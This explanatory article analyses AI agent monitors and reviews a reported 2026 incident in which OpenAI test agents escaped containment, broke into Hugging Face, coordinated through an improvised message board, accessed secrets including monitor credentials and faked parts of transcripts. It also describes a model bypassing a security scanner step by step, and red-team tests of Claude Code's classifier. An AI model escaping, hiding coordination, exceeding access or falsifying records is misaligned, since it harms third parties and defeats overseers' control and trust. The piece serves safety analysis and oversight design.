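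The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people guarding their own systems may be more careful. But the difference is large enough that auto mode is probably the better monitor for someone who approves prompts without checking them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. It made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

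Auto mode did much worse in an outside test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, allowing 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81 per cent). The test used 128 scenarios based on four routine administrative tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do.

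These scenarios were artificial, and Claude Opus labelled the actions with some human checking, so the 81 per cent miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. According to the published totals, the classifier received 91 of the 142 bad actions and missed 64. An earlier tier let the other 51 through without sending them to the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack each of several agents with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even with the permission checks off, so the test provides almost no evidence about the monitor.

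In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called auto-review has another model check tool calls that need extra permissions, then block risky ones or ask the user. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI has since released a new version.

### Following a whole run

Checking one action at a time works less well for agents that run for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that tried to obtain solutions other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner stopped its first attempt, the model got around the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable, and told the user it was doing so.

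OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire run so far. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and it can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. This gives the monitor less authority than Claude Code's classifier, because the user who can overrule it also wants the task finished.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but it gives no error rates and doesn't name the model that does the monitoring. The long-running model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so a small test is hard to interpret.

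OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. One was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but the monitor had let it through, so a miss like that should count as serious when judging the monitor.

OpenAI also has monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions and report to staff. Before July 2026, these monitors covered many of its large reinforcement-learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the breach.

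### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an improvised message board.

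OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe several earlier signs:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alerts |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
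| 5 July | Another alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach, which had taken place on 11–13 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the breach on 20 July |

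Hugging Face announced the breach three days before the alert that led OpenAI to connect the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI made that connection nine days after the intrusion began. The alert came from agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A monitor can fail at three points, and a rough formula shows how they combine:

$$\text{share of harmful runs stopped in time} = C \times D \times R$$

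Here $C$ is the share of harmful runs that the monitor covers, $D$ is the share of covered harmful runs that it detects, and $R$ is the share of detected runs that someone stops in time. If each is 90 per cent, the result is about 73 per cent. If any one of them is zero, the result is zero, however high the other two are.

OpenAI's reasoning monitors failed because they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on coding agents rather than research work. It had also turned off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to turn off a monitor that blocks actions, since blocking would lower the score, but a monitor that only alerts staff could have run without changing the score.

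OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests, which the staff on call on 27 June had decided not to do.

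Detection also failed in some cases. The security tool noticed unusual activity in OpenAI's network and accounts, but none of the three alerts in the table was about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, so tracking that rate alone would not have revealed a sharp rise in the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data.

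The records weren't fully reliable. Redwood Research, which took part in an outside investigation, reports that agents successfully faked parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Axios doesn't report that they used those credentials. But an agent that has its monitor's credentials may be able to tamper with the monitor, so the tool didn't meet Anderson's first requirement, that a monitor be tamperproof, even though it was separate software.

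The response failed repeatedly, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these failures. The events of 27 June support that emphasis, because a monitor had worked and responders had correctly traced the cause, yet the test went on. On 5 July OpenAI acted, but treated the problem mainly as a compromised service. It repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had rebuilt their message board. Better detection alone would have sent more alerts to people who did not yet understand them.

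### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in any reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in the class of Sol's successor, Astra, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and says it did so partly to expand its monitoring coverage.

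OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts are more specific than the old ones. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had decided that it needed to stop.

eWeek describes this as an immediate halt, but a person still has to order the pause. OpenAI's goal is to send a notification within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so an alert that meets both targets could still take an hour to stop anything. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases.

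OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. More of its automated graders will judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible. This addresses a cause of the breach, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. But OpenAI will need to keep some monitors' findings out of training, so that it can tell whether the agents have really improved.

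### Outsiders who need permission

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR had already called for such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The case for independent involvement is strong, because a company that investigates its own failure chooses what to look for and what to publish, and has a commercial interest in making the failure look small.

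The three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their summary. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The most important limit on the outside investigators was probably the period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something on various dates between late May and 19 July, but none of those dates fall within that period. The investigation could therefore explain a good deal about how the agents behaved but very little about why OpenAI's monitoring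 and response failed, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of that failure.

Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong raised further objections. The investigators couldn't run the model that did most of the damage. They had too little time to read the transcripts themselves, so they relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the breach. In one case a reviewing model did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing model then suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action. The investigators found no evidence that either model had deliberately slanted its account. Still, an investigation separate from the company can depend on the company's own model for much of its judgement.

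One commenter argued that the report could not count as independent because the investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their data proved inadequate, which METR says greatly strengthened the report. The investigators published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI and disclosed the limits on their work, so the arrangement produced real information. But OpenAI decided how much they could find out, and it could refuse the next request. The commenter suggested legislation that would make companies submit to an investigation after a sufficiently severe incident.

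Outsiders can also test a monitor before anything goes wrong. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode's classifier. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The second set is valuable because a developer can't tune a monitor to pass a test it hasn't seen, but Apollo could run that test only because Anthropic invited it.

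Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems and announced it without asking OpenAI. But it had no access to OpenAI's tests, so confirming who was responsible required evidence from both companies. An outsider with its own source of information can be fully independent and still know too little. It may learn much more by working inside the developer, but only under conditions the developer sets.

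### Making the case in advance

A safety case has to be made before a system is deployed, whereas an investigation comes after the damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used this method. For an AI agent, the argument would have to cover the agent's training, the environment that contains it and the monitoring, because if one is weak, the argument must rely more on the others.

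Consider what OpenAI would have had to argue on 7 July, before it restarted the hacking tests:

| Claim | Evidence by 7 July |
|---|---|
| The agents will stay within the limits of the task | Agents had taken control of an internal service during the same kind of test |
| The test environment will contain them | OpenAI had tested it and had just made repairs, but agents had reached the internet in May |
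| A monitor will detect an escape | The reasoning monitors didn't cover these tests, though security tools had raised alerts |
| Staff will stop the test in time | On 27 June they had traced an alert to the test and let it continue |

The claim about containment might have persuaded a reviewer, since OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about. But the agents then used flaws that nobody knew about. A safety case can't rule out such flaws, so it shouldn't rest on containment alone. People at OpenAI already had evidence that the other three claims were weak, but the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the alert in July didn't have the same information. To write the case, someone would have had to bring that information together before the tests resumed.
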